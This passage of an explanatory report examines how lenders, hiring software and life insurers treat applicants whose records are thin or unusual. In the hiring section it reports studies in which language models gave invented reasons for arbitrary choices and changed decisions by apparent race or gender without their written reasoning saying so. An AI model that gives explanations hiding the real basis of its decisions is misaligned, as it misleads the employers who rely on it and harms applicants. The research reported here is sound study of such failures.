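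Comparing only denials would miss this gap. Its cause is unclear. Lenders may ask Black applicants for more documents or give them less help finding those documents, or the applicants' incomes may be harder to document. The public mortgage data also omit credit scores, so differences in credit history could explain part of the gap.

According to MBA NewsLink's *The Mortgage Market Is Growing. Don't Confuse That With Recovery*, about 40% of applications from non-Hispanic white borrowers in 2025 didn't lead to a funded loan, and the share was higher for Black, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. These figures appear to include denials as well as abandoned applications, so they are too broad to use as drop-out rates.

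NCRC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for fair access to credit, reports that the shares of home-purchase applications that end in a loan, a denial, a withdrawal or an incomplete file barely change from year to year. It also points out that the data cover only people who apply. They leave out someone who doesn't apply because she has no credit score and expects to be refused.

### The dispute over disparate impact

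A lender that refuses everyone without a credit score could exclude a larger share of one ethnic group than another, even though it applies the same rule to all applicants. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and Regulation B long treated it as a possible violation unless the lender had a legitimate business justification.

The CFPB removed that protection in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted its proposal despite receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the agency had already dropped disparate impact from its supervision and enforcement to focus on direct evidence of intentional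 discrimination. A minimum-data rule in a scoring formula is unlikely to produce such evidence.

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. This is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the law.

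Lenders can't safely ignore disparate impact in the meantime. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages. States also have their own rules. Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general stated in September 2026 guidance that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable.

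The CFPB's rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans designed for groups with poor access to credit. Its three main changes don't affect the notice requirements, so the pharmacist would still get her letter about missing documents. Even under the old rule, lacking a score wasn't enough for a claim. An applicant also had to show that the lender's policy fell more heavily on a legally protected group, such as people of a particular national origin. Someone with an unusual career history would have struggled to identify such a group.

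## What happens to uncertain applicants in hiring?

In the United States, a lender that denies a mortgage must give the applicant its reasons or explain how to request them. Employers usually have no such duty when they turn down a job applicant, and many never send a rejection. The applicant stays on a ranked list while the recruiter hires someone ranked higher.

### From application to shortlist

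Suppose the woman who spent six years caring for a parent applies to be an office manager at a large company. Employers combine the steps differently, but her application might go through all of these:

- The form asks knockout questions, such as whether she has the right to work or has held a similar job in the past five years. Some answers end the application at once.
- Parsing software splits her résumé into fields for employers, job titles, dates and qualifications.
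- A matching program compares those fields with the job description and gives her a score.
- She records answers to set interview questions or plays short online games, and a model scores her performance.
- A recruiter opens the ranked list and reads from the top until there are enough people to interview.

Knockout questions are the only screening step that has to reject anyone. At the other steps, missing or unusual information can move an applicant down the list instead.

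For example, the pharmacist might apply for a hospital job where the matching program awards up to 40 points for skills, 30 for recent experience and 30 for the required degree. She has all three, but the parser doesn't recognise her foreign university and leaves the degree field blank. A blank earns no points, so she scores 70, the same as if she had no degree. The program could instead give her the average degree points of people with similar records. If 80% of them hold an accepted degree, she would get 24 points for hers and score 94. That is a better estimate, but if 60 applicants score higher and the recruiter reads only the top 50 files, nobody will open hers.

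If screening software can't read a two-column résumé properly, it may get several fields wrong at once. For example, it may attach dates to the wrong jobs, so that years of experience disappear. An applicant who has spent the past six years as a carer can lose the points for recent experience even when the software reads her résumé correctly, although the program may have little evidence about how people with such gaps perform. The recruiter sees a single number for each applicant and can't tell whether it reflects a known weakness or missing information.

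The effect of a low ranking depends on how many people apply. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half still reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. In the paper's own data from large employers, each job drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read.

### The Hidden Workers survey

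*Hidden Workers: Untapped Talent* (2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed executives and found that 88% of employers agreed their hiring process screened out qualified, highly skilled candidates because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. About half of the companies filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months, which would exclude the carer with a six-year gap.

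The survey recorded what employers believed about their own systems. It didn't follow individual applicants or test whether those screened out could have done the work. Bommasani and colleagues still rely on it for the estimate that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and for the claim that people whom an algorithm doesn't recommend are likely to be rejected without a human considering them. Their own study adds a record of what happened to the same people at different employers, which the survey couldn't provide.

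### Rejection by many employers at once

Suppose a screening system wrongly turns away people like the carer 30% of the time, and she applies to five employers. If each has its own system and their errors are independent, the chance that all five turn her away is $0.3^5$, or about 1 in 400. If all five use the same model with the same cutoff, that chance is 30%. The expected number of wrongful rejections is 1.5 in both cases, but the shared model concentrates them on fewer people.

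Computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many firms relying on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) analyses a simple labour market in which firms take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate. Each firm can use its own ranking or buy a more accurate one from a vendor that sells the same ranking to everybody. They show that firms can make worse hires overall when they all buy the shared ranking, even though it is more accurate than any firm's own. A firm with its own ranking independently assesses the candidates whom earlier firms passed over, while a firm with the shared ranking takes the next name on the list.

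In this model, every firm fills its job whichever ranking it uses. If a shared algorithm keeps the carer out of five jobs, five other people get them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore focuses on which candidates get jobs. It also describes Kyle Behm, who applied to one firm after another without success and later learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. The objection to monoculture is strongest in cases like his, where the same error keeps a person out of job after job and the resulting unemployment makes the next one harder to get.

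Employers can all reject the same applicants even if they don't buy identical models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that outcomes become more alike whenever systems share components. It also pointed out that human recruiters with the same prejudices can all reject the same people without any software.

### Records from one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues tested the idea on records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The data cover 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

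For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. A high score meant an applicant played like people who already had the job. An employer that had rarely hired people like the carer would have had few of them among those employees.

The study treats scores above 0.5 as "recommend" and lower ones as "do not recommend". An applicant at 0.49, where the model is close to undecided, therefore gets the same result as one at 0.01. Some clients saw red, yellow and green labels, but yellow meant "recommend" and green meant "highly recommend", so no label meant "uncertain". The company also reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect almost a year of applications.

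The researchers compared how often people failed everywhere they applied with what independent decisions would produce. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance that someone who applies to $k$ positions gets no recommendation is

$$P(\text{no recommendation}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1-s_j)$$

On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. If every position had that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would fail at all four, and about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied to ten would fail at all ten. The observed figures were 10% and 4%. (The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rate, so this comparison is only rough, but the observed rate was significantly higher than their baseline too.)

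This doesn't prove the algorithms made the same mistakes. If some applicants really are weaker at most jobs, even accurate employers deciding separately will tend to reject the same people. The researchers had no independent measure of ability, so they couldn't tell how many of the applicants rejected everywhere would have been good hires.

For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions by the firms would produce. They take this as a sign that the excess in the pymetrics data may come from centralised screening. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment's designers had made the fictional résumés about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that would lead separate employers to agree.

 

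To test whether people could avoid being rejected everywhere by applying more widely, the researchers had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants, as if each had applied for every job. Of the 939 people with usable results, none failed all 495 models, and even the least successful got 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, which limited people to positions related to the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that a recruiter considers.

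Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. That ratio of 0.90 is above the 0.8 threshold that American regulators generally use. When the researchers looked at each position separately, however, Black applicants fell below that threshold by a statistically significant margin at 10.6% of the positions with enough data. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers also point out that someone can fail the screening everywhere they apply without belonging to any group that discrimination law protects. Regulators' existing data can't link one person's results across employers.

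### How stable a language model's scores are

A general-purpose language model can read a whole résumé and return a score or a yes-or-no answer, without a parser. This may help people whose layouts confuse older software, but the results can vary between runs because language models usually choose their words by sampling from a probability distribution. If a model gives "interview" a 55% probability and "reject" 45%, two runs on the same résumé will disagree about half the time, compared with about a tenth of the time at 95% and 5%. An uncertain applicant's result therefore depends more on chance, and an employer that runs the model only once won't notice.

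*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) had popular chatbots repeatedly rate résumés for three jobs and found that their reliability "varied dramatically". Every chatbot distinguished between the jobs, but the variation in ratings between jobs was 2,627 times the variation within them for ChatGPT's fast mode and only 18 times for Grok's. Some of the variation within a job could come from differences in applicants' details rather than chance.

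Switching models can change the result as well. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) found that three language models disagreed on the final judgement for 39% of résumés. An applicant rejected by one employer's model could therefore be accepted by an employer that uses a different one. If employers all used the same model with its randomness switched off, she would lose that second chance.

A résumé's wording can also affect how a system screens it. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested six small open models on résumés that changed in presentation but not in the candidate's competence. It treats choosing the right candidate and making the same choice after rewording as separate properties, since a system can have one without the other. Simple keyword matching was stable in this test, mainly because the reworded résumés kept many of the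 key phrases.

*When AI Should Not Decide* reports an early round of tests in which an evaluator judged three versions of an interview answer about duplicate orders in a software system. The versions were meant to contain the same information, but the evaluator advanced one and rejected the other two. Such instability was uncommon, as the evaluator gave consistent recommendations for 25 of 27 sets of equivalent answers.

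### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Standard fairness tests count right and wrong answers but ignore the model's confidence. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, proposes a measure that includes confidence. In its example, a model reads a sentence about a doctor and a nurse and has to work out whom "his" or "her" refers to. Two models might both wrongly link "his" to the doctor, one with high confidence and the other with low confidence. A standard test treats them as equally biased, while the new measure counts the confident error as worse.

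The same idea could apply to résumés, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups but less confident about one of them, as in Kuzucu and colleagues' artificial data. But Wang and colleagues' example is about pronouns and occupations, not hiring decisions.

Calibration is hard to check in résumé experiments because the applicants are usually fictional. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) built 24,024 pairs of profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The two profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white Americans, which is a good way to isolate the effect of a name. But no one hires these candidates, so there is no later job performance to compare with the model's confidence.

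Even the direction of the effect has varied between studies. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that older models, including GPT-3.5, often accepted Hispanic men least, and that several favoured white men. In more recent tests, Castleman and colleagues found the opposite for white men. An employer can't assume that a bias measured in one model will appear in its successor.

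No published study appears to test whether a hiring model's confidence matches its accuracy equally well for applicants with different names, dialects and disabilities. Research has found that disclosing a disability can change a model's decision, which is a serious problem, but this doesn't show how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Answers based on too little evidence

How often a model declines to choose between equally qualified candidates depends heavily on the model and the prompt. When Castleman and colleagues gave models two equally qualified software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose 99% of the time, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B declined 18% of the time. Some models described the candidates as equal but picked one anyway, giving invented reasons such as "better formatting". After the researchers reworded the prompt by hand, Gemma 3 12B's rate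 of declining rose from 37% to 89%. When a language model reworded the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 95% to 72%.

The models also declined to choose between candidates when one was better qualified. When one candidate had a single extra relevant qualification, GPT-5 picked that candidate 83% to 90% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B did so only about half the time. On résumés adapted from real ones that people had posted online, correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points and unnecessary abstentions rose by 10. Real careers are messier than generated ones, so tests on artificial résumés probably understate how often a model would fail to choose between real applicants.

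No published study appears to measure how often a hiring system with a confidence threshold abstains on each demographic group. Castleman and colleagues come closest. They found similar error rates across race and gender, but they counted both abstentions and choices of the weaker candidate as errors. Most of the errors were abstentions, so the abstention rates were probably similar too, at least when one candidate was clearly better.

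*When AI Should Not Decide* describes an attempt to make a model distinguish a bad answer from an incomplete one. The rules reject a candidate only if an answer contains explicit evidence of poor practice, and advance one only if there is evidence of competence on all three criteria. They defer the decision in all other cases. A simple points system, by contrast, can give a candidate who leaves something out the same low score as one who describes doing it badly.

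In the final test, 72 of the 216 answers were meant to contain too little information for a decision, but the full system made a recommendation on 51 of them. All four of its unsupported recommendations to advance were in this group. The reference judgements called for deferral on only 22 of the 216 answers, so many of the "incomplete" answers may have contained more information than intended. Or the reference judgements, like the system, may have failed to account for missing information, because the same family of models wrote the answers and most of the judgements.

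The rewording rule described earlier withheld ten recommendations that matched the reference judgements, and all ten came from five sets of answers. In each set, the system would have advanced two versions and deferred the third, so under the rule it deferred all three.

### Prompts that ask for only the strongest candidates

Employers with thousands of applicants may tell a model to pick only the best. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that part.

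The models classified each résumé separately as a yes or a no, with no way to indicate uncertainty. Without the other applicants for comparison, a model has to estimate where the top tenth begins. If only 10% of applicants deserve an interview, rejecting everyone is correct 90% of the time, although the true positive rate is zero.

Strict selection also brought back racial and gender gaps that other precautions had removed. All the prompts included an instruction against bias, which worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added details about Meta, three leading models favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated this gap, but the top-10% instruction made it reappear. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Strict selection may bring the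 gaps back because it leaves more résumés close to the cutoff, where a small influence can change the answer.

The models' explanations didn't reveal the problem. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks (Marks works at Anthropic) recommend testing hiring models under realistic conditions and changing their internal calculations instead of relying on prompts. They found the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender, then shifted each résumé's activity to the midpoint between groups. This kept the gaps between groups below 2.5 points in the open models they tested. The method makes a model less sensitive to an applicant's apparent race and gender, but it doesn't help applicants whose records are hard to interpret, whatever their group.

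### Mobley v. Workday

The main American court case on automated screening concerns Workday, whose hiring software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability, and four other plaintiffs over 40 joined him. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, they say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

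That order, issued on 16 May 2025, let other applicants join the age discrimination claim. It didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explained that the company could challenge the group again after the two sides exchanged evidence. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

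Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as HR Dive reported. Judge Rita Lin allowed the claims. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, in June 2026 she also refused to dismiss claims under California law, and in July she denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims. By September, the plaintiffs were seeking to represent a wider class of applicants, as BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported.

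On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed classes and break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions, that each chooses which features to switch on, and that the classes could include millions of people. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that didn't use a disputed feature as from the 112 that did.

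If that comparison is accurate, it weakens the case that the software caused the rejections. But when thousands of people apply for a job, most are rejected or hear nothing under any screening method, so similar experiences don't show that different methods would reject the same people.

Membership of the age group depends on whether Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" a person. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Applicants would struggle to provide that evidence, because someone who hears nothing back can't tell whether a program ranked her low, a recruiter rejected her or nobody opened her file. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

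## What happens to uncertain applicants in insurance?

A job applicant whom the software ranks low may never get a closer look. Life insurers usually do have a next step for people they can't assess from records alone, which is a medical examination. The traditional process puts every applicant through one, along with blood and urine tests. Since 2012, American insurers have increasingly let some applicants skip these, a practice called accelerated underwriting. (Underwriting is the work of deciding whether to insure someone and at what price.)

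### From application to offer

Suppose the newly arrived pharmacist applies for $500,000 of life insurance. Insurers differ in the details, but her application would go through roughly these steps:

- The insurer checks that her age and the size of the policy are within the fast route's limits. Klein and Li (2023), in *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*, surveyed 24 American insurers and found that the most common limits were ages 18 to 60 and policies of $100,000 to $1 million.
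- She answers questions about her health, smoking and family history.
- Software requests her prescription history, her driving record and any information that other insurers have shared about her. Over half of the 27 companies in Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting trends*, a survey from autumn 2024, also used credit data.
- An algorithm, which may combine fixed rules with a predictive model, determines whether she can skip the medical tests. At many insurers it also sets her risk class, which determines her price.
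- If she qualifies, she may get an offer within hours. Otherwise, she takes the traditional route.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *Accelerated Underwriting*, updated in April 2026, acknowledges that for some applicants "the available data will be insufficient" and that they will still need the examination. The pharmacist could easily be one of them. An empty prescription record might mean that she is healthy or that she bought her medicines abroad. As with mortgage referrals, though, some people fail the screening because they are clearly poor risks.

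Some insurers have a middle route, in which an underwriter reads the applicant's medical records and can still waive the tests. Thirteen of the 24 companies in Klein and Li's survey had one in their main programme.

Most applicants don't get the fast route. The insurers expected 59% of their 2022 applications to fall within the age and amount limits and 46% of those to qualify for a waiver, or about 27% of all applications. PartnerRe's *Accelerated Underwriting* (2024), a survey of 25 insurers that spring, reported an average of 25% of all applicants, with a range from 3% to 63%.

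### How long the traditional route takes

Three industry surveys give similar figures for the average wait:

| Survey | Fast route | Full underwriting |
|---|---|---|
| LIMRA, published March 2020 | 9 days | 27 days |
| PartnerRe, spring 2024 | 8 days | 28 days |
| Gen Re, 2024 | 5 days | 23 days |

The figures from LIMRA, an industry research group, come from InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers Seek Growth Through Accelerated Underwriting* (2020), and the last row is from Gen Re's *From AU to Next Gen*. The examination probably accounts for only part of the difference of about 18 to 20 days, because people with complicated medical histories are more likely to be on the slower route and would take longer to assess even without an examination.

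### How many people drop out

In January 2020, Chris Stehno of Deloitte told insurance regulators that 20% to 25% of people gave up during a traditional process lasting 30 to 40 days, according to *Accelerated Underwriting Could Close The Life Insurance Gap* (Hilton, 2020). He said that shortening the process raised the placement rate, the share of cases that end with a policy in force, from 75% to around 95%.

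Insurers in PartnerRe's survey saw no significant boost in placement rates, which were 60% to 98% on the fast route and 66% to 85% with full underwriting. But PartnerRe counted only policies that the insurer had already issued, so the rates leave out anyone who gave up while waiting for a blood test. Stehno's 75% seems to include such people, since it matches the drop-out figure.

Comparing insurers doesn't help much either, because the way a company sells its policies could hide any effect of the examination. In Munich Re's survey, the companies that accelerated the most applications had the lowest placement rates, but they also tended to sell directly to consumers. Companies with their own agents accelerated fewer applications and placed more policies.

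Klein and Li provide better evidence because they counted both people who withdrew and people who turned down a finished policy. In 2022, insurers expected 13% of applicants within the fast route's limits to withdraw, compared with 15% of fully underwritten applicants. These figures understate the difference between the routes because the first group includes people who failed the fast route and then had the tests. An earlier edition of the survey, covering January 2017 to September 2018, separated those people from applicants whose tests were waived. Withdrawals and policies that applicants turned down together came to about 10% when the insurer waived the tests and 16% when it didn't.

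Klein and Li's averages for 2021 also make it possible to work out what happened on each route, among applicants within the limits:

| What the application needed | Share of applications | Policy issued | Withdrawn or not taken | Declined or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither an underwriter nor fluid samples | 18% | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| An underwriter only | 37% | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| An underwriter and fluid samples | 44% | 73% | 18% | 9% |

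The calculation uses rounded averages, so the 11% drop-out rate in the first row could be from about 8% to 14%. Still, the gap between the fastest and slowest routes is about seven percentage points, much smaller than Stehno's figures imply. Drop-out was also no higher with fluid samples than without them, so the wait may put people off more than giving samples does. Most people on the slowest route did get a policy.

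Anyone who drops out of the slow route and ends up without cover counts as excluded, but the surveys don't show how many of those who dropped out bought a policy elsewhere.

### Random holdouts

It takes years to learn from deaths whether the fast route works, because most programmes are fairly new and few of their mostly young, healthy customers have died. Many insurers therefore use random holdouts, in which they randomly pick some applicants who have qualified for the fast route, examine them anyway and compare the two results. In Gen Re's 2024 survey, 63% of insurers did this. Munich Re's *Random holdouts*, a paper about the Canadian market, reports that insurers held out about 5% of eligible applications for $500,000 or more in 2025.

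Klein and Li's averages for 2022, which are partly insurers' forecasts, show what the examinations find, and what each finding implies for the expected number of deaths:

| Result of the full examination | Share of holdouts | Deaths relative to the fast route's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better risk class | 8% | 0.75 |
| Same risk class | 71% | 1 |
| Up to two classes worse | 13% | 1.25 |
| More than two classes worse | 3% | 2 |
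| Undisclosed smoker | 3% | 2 |
| Declined or postponed | 2% | 6 |

Multiplying each share by its weight and adding the results gives 1.17, or 17% more deaths than the insurer would expect if the fast route had put everyone in the right class. The 2% whom the insurer would have declined or postponed contribute 10 of those 17 points. The weights are Klein and Li's rough judgements, so the total is approximate. In *Accelerated Underwriting*, Seeman and Herzog (2024) used a larger collection of audits, covering 33,000 people in 30 programmes, and estimated 12% extra mortality based on random holdouts.

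Holdouts also provide the best evidence on whether examinations drive people away, because applicants are selected for them at random. In a 2022 survey that Seeman and Herzog cite, an average of 10% withdrew after being selected. PartnerRe's insurers reported 5% to 20%. Some of these people would have withdrawn anyway, and others may have left because the tests would have exposed a lie about smoking, so the share of honest applicants lost to the examination is probably lower. Everyone selected had qualified for the fast route, so people with thin or worrying records might react differently.

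The method finds people whom the fast route should have stopped, but not those it stopped unnecessarily. An insurer can look for the second group in its ordinary records. If 70 of every 100 people who fail the fast route get a good risk class after the examination, the insurer may be sending too many healthy people for tests. A lender has no such record of the people it refuses, and would have to approve some at random to get one.

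### Who falls out of the fast route

Klein and Li break down access to the fast route only by age. In 2022, insurers expected to waive the tests for 50% of eligible applicants under 40 and 41% of older ones. Seeman and Herzog found that the extra mortality was over 1.25 times as high for men as for women, but that figure reflects mistakes about applicants who qualified and doesn't show which applicants failed to qualify.

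No published figures appear to show how often applicants of different ethnic groups, incomes or countries of origin fail the fast route. Fifteen of 23 insurers told Klein and Li that they tested for unfair discrimination, but the survey doesn't give the results. One insurer said it doesn't ask applicants about protected characteristics. Hilton (2021), in *Accelerated Underwriting Data Reporting Pushed To 2024*, wrote that data reporting to regulators was delayed because everyone first had to agree on what "accelerated underwriting" meant.

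Applicants with few medical records may do badly. LIMRA's *Chasing Amazon* reports that searches of medical claims and electronic health records find a match less often than searches of prescription databases. Some insurers require a digital health record for their largest policies, according to Munich Re. A healthy man who hasn't seen a doctor for ten years might not meet that requirement, even though someone with well-controlled asthma could.

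More data won't necessarily put more applicants on the fast route. Munich Re suggests that new data sources reveal conditions that older programmes would have missed, which may be one reason the share of applicants on that route has barely grown since 2020. Bank statements had the same effect on some of the imaginary lender's applicants.

Applicants often don't learn why they failed. Twenty of the 24 insurers in Klein and Li's survey tracked the reasons, but only ten of those gave them to the applicant or the agent. The pharmacist might never find out that the problem was an empty record, so she might not think to offer her foreign medical file.

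### The insurers' case

Insurers can reply that the fast route doesn't leave the pharmacist worse off, because everyone would have had the examination under the older process. Full underwriting can still put her in the same risk class as someone on the fast route, and 8% of the random holdouts got a better one. Stehno also argued that clearing the easy cases gives underwriters more time for the hard ones.

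Nearly three quarters of applicants on the slowest route got a policy, which is strong evidence against the charge that insurers refuse uncertain applicants. The evidence on price is less complete, because the survey doesn't compare the risk classes of similar people on each route. If insurers charge the same premiums on both routes, people who had the examination may also help pay for the extra deaths among those who didn't, although savings on tests offset some of that cost.

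The fast route could also change which customers agents want. Stehno estimated that an agent earned about $300 for selling a $500,000 policy, which took 20 hours with traditional underwriting and five with accelerated underwriting. That is about $15 an hour with traditional underwriting and $60 with accelerated. An agent who can guess who will qualify for the fast route has a reason to call those people first.

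The insurers' case depends on uncertain applicants being able to take an examination instead, but some products don't offer one. Munich Re's definition of accelerated underwriting includes programmes that waive the tests for everyone and automatically decline anyone who doesn't meet the requirements. Pickett and Cusumano (2023), in *A Pinch of Accelerated Underwriting and a Dash of Simplified Issue*, warn that "gray" cases may not fit a product that needs fully automatic decisions, and that stricter thresholds mean more refusals. They suggest offering these applicants another product, such as a policy that pays only for accidental death. Such a policy wouldn't pay the pharmacist's family if she died of cancer.

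Full automation is still uncommon. In Munich Re's 2024 survey, insurers accelerated an average of 11% of cases with no human review, but they predicted that by 2030 they would underwrite 49% of their life insurance business without an underwriter. The effect on uncertain applicants will depend on whether insurers keep traditional underwriting for the remaining cases.

### Current rules

The NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, adopted guidance on accelerated underwriting in August 2024. The guidance advises regulators on how to review these programmes and doesn't instruct insurers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC working group adopts long-awaited accelerated underwriting guidance*. The June draft, NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance* (2024), advised regulators to consider whether the data are accurate and whether insurers have checked them for unfair discrimination.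 The guidance also emphasises letting consumers challenge and correct their data. Such corrections would help someone whose file contains a stranger's prescriptions more than someone whose file is empty. In late 2024, the NAIC disbanded the group that wrote the guidance, and other committees now oversee the subject.

Colorado bans insurers from using outside consumer data and predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Its Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to have a system for testing for such discrimination. The state released a draft rule on how life insurers should test in September 2023, and an industry association proposed its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). Colorado had not adopted a testing rule when it reissued a bulletin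 on 10 June 2026. Until it does, insurers don't have to describe their testing in their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

Britain has a more direct rule for travel insurance. Since April 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority has required insurers to point some customers with medical conditions to a directory of specialist firms. According to *New rules to help people with health issues get cheaper travel insurance* (Faith, 2020), the rule applies when an insurer refuses or cancels cover because of a condition, excludes the condition or charges more for it. The insurer must give the directory's phone number and website and explain what the directory is for. The customer still has to contact the specialists, who don't have to offer cover.

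*FCA publishes PEMC travel insurance signposting review* (Financial Institutions News, 2024) reports that the FCA's 2024 review credited the rule with 21,000 additional policies, a smaller effect than the regulator had expected. Rising medical costs may be part of the reason, because customers who find a specialist insurer willing to cover them may not be able to afford the premium.

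## Does sending uncertain cases to a person solve the problem?

Sending an uncertain case to a person helps if the reviewer has something the model lacks, such as time to read the file properly, information that isn't in it, or better judgement of unusual cases. A life insurer's medical examination produces new facts about an applicant, but lenders and employers more often send the case to a member of staff, who may have only the file the model used.

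Some evidence supports sending uncertain cases to a person. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) describes an image classification experiment in which the best results by far came from an AI that passed the images it was uncertain about to people. When people chose which images to give to the AI, the results were worse, partly because people misjudged their own ability.

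### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same penalty for every abstention, however good the reviewer is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the reviewer's own errors, a method they called learning to defer. The system's total loss is

$$L = \sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, m_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, h_i)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome, $m_i$ is the model's prediction and $h_i$ is the reviewer's. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is, and $s_i$ is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't. If the reviewer does equally well on every case, the method reduces to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty.

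Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all errors cost the same. The system should refer a case $x$ when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le P(\text{reviewer is right} \mid x)$$

Suppose the lender's model is 55% confident about both the baker and the newly arrived pharmacist. A loan officer who can read an order book is right about 75% of bakers, but she can't read foreign bank statements and is right about only half of recent migrants. Because the system gives each case to whichever is more likely to be right, the model or the officer, it refers the baker but decides the pharmacist's case itself, with a prediction barely better than a coin toss. Applicants whom neither the model nor the officer can assess accurately can therefore lose the human review that a simple confidence threshold would have given them.

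The method can also help a minority group. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the reviewer classifies the majority group perfectly, while a simple model trained on everyone does badly on both groups. Training the model and the referral rule together makes it possible to fit the model to the minority group while the reviewer handles the majority.

Madras and colleagues used the COMPAS data to test what happens when reviewers are flawed. They simulated the reviewer with a second model, whose inputs also included whether each defendant later reoffended violently. They made this reviewer unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about defendants of below-average age. The system learned to refer fewer younger defendants and more older ones, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone. When the reviewer was strongly biased by race, the system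 referred the two racial groups at different rates to compensate.

A real loan officer doesn't know part of the outcome in advance, so the experiment probably makes referral look more effective than it would be in practice. The method also needs past cases with both a reviewer's decision and a true outcome, and lenders don't have true outcomes for the people they refused. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists missing data, changes in experts' behaviour and limits on their availability as outside the scope of its analysis.

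### Reviewers with limited hours

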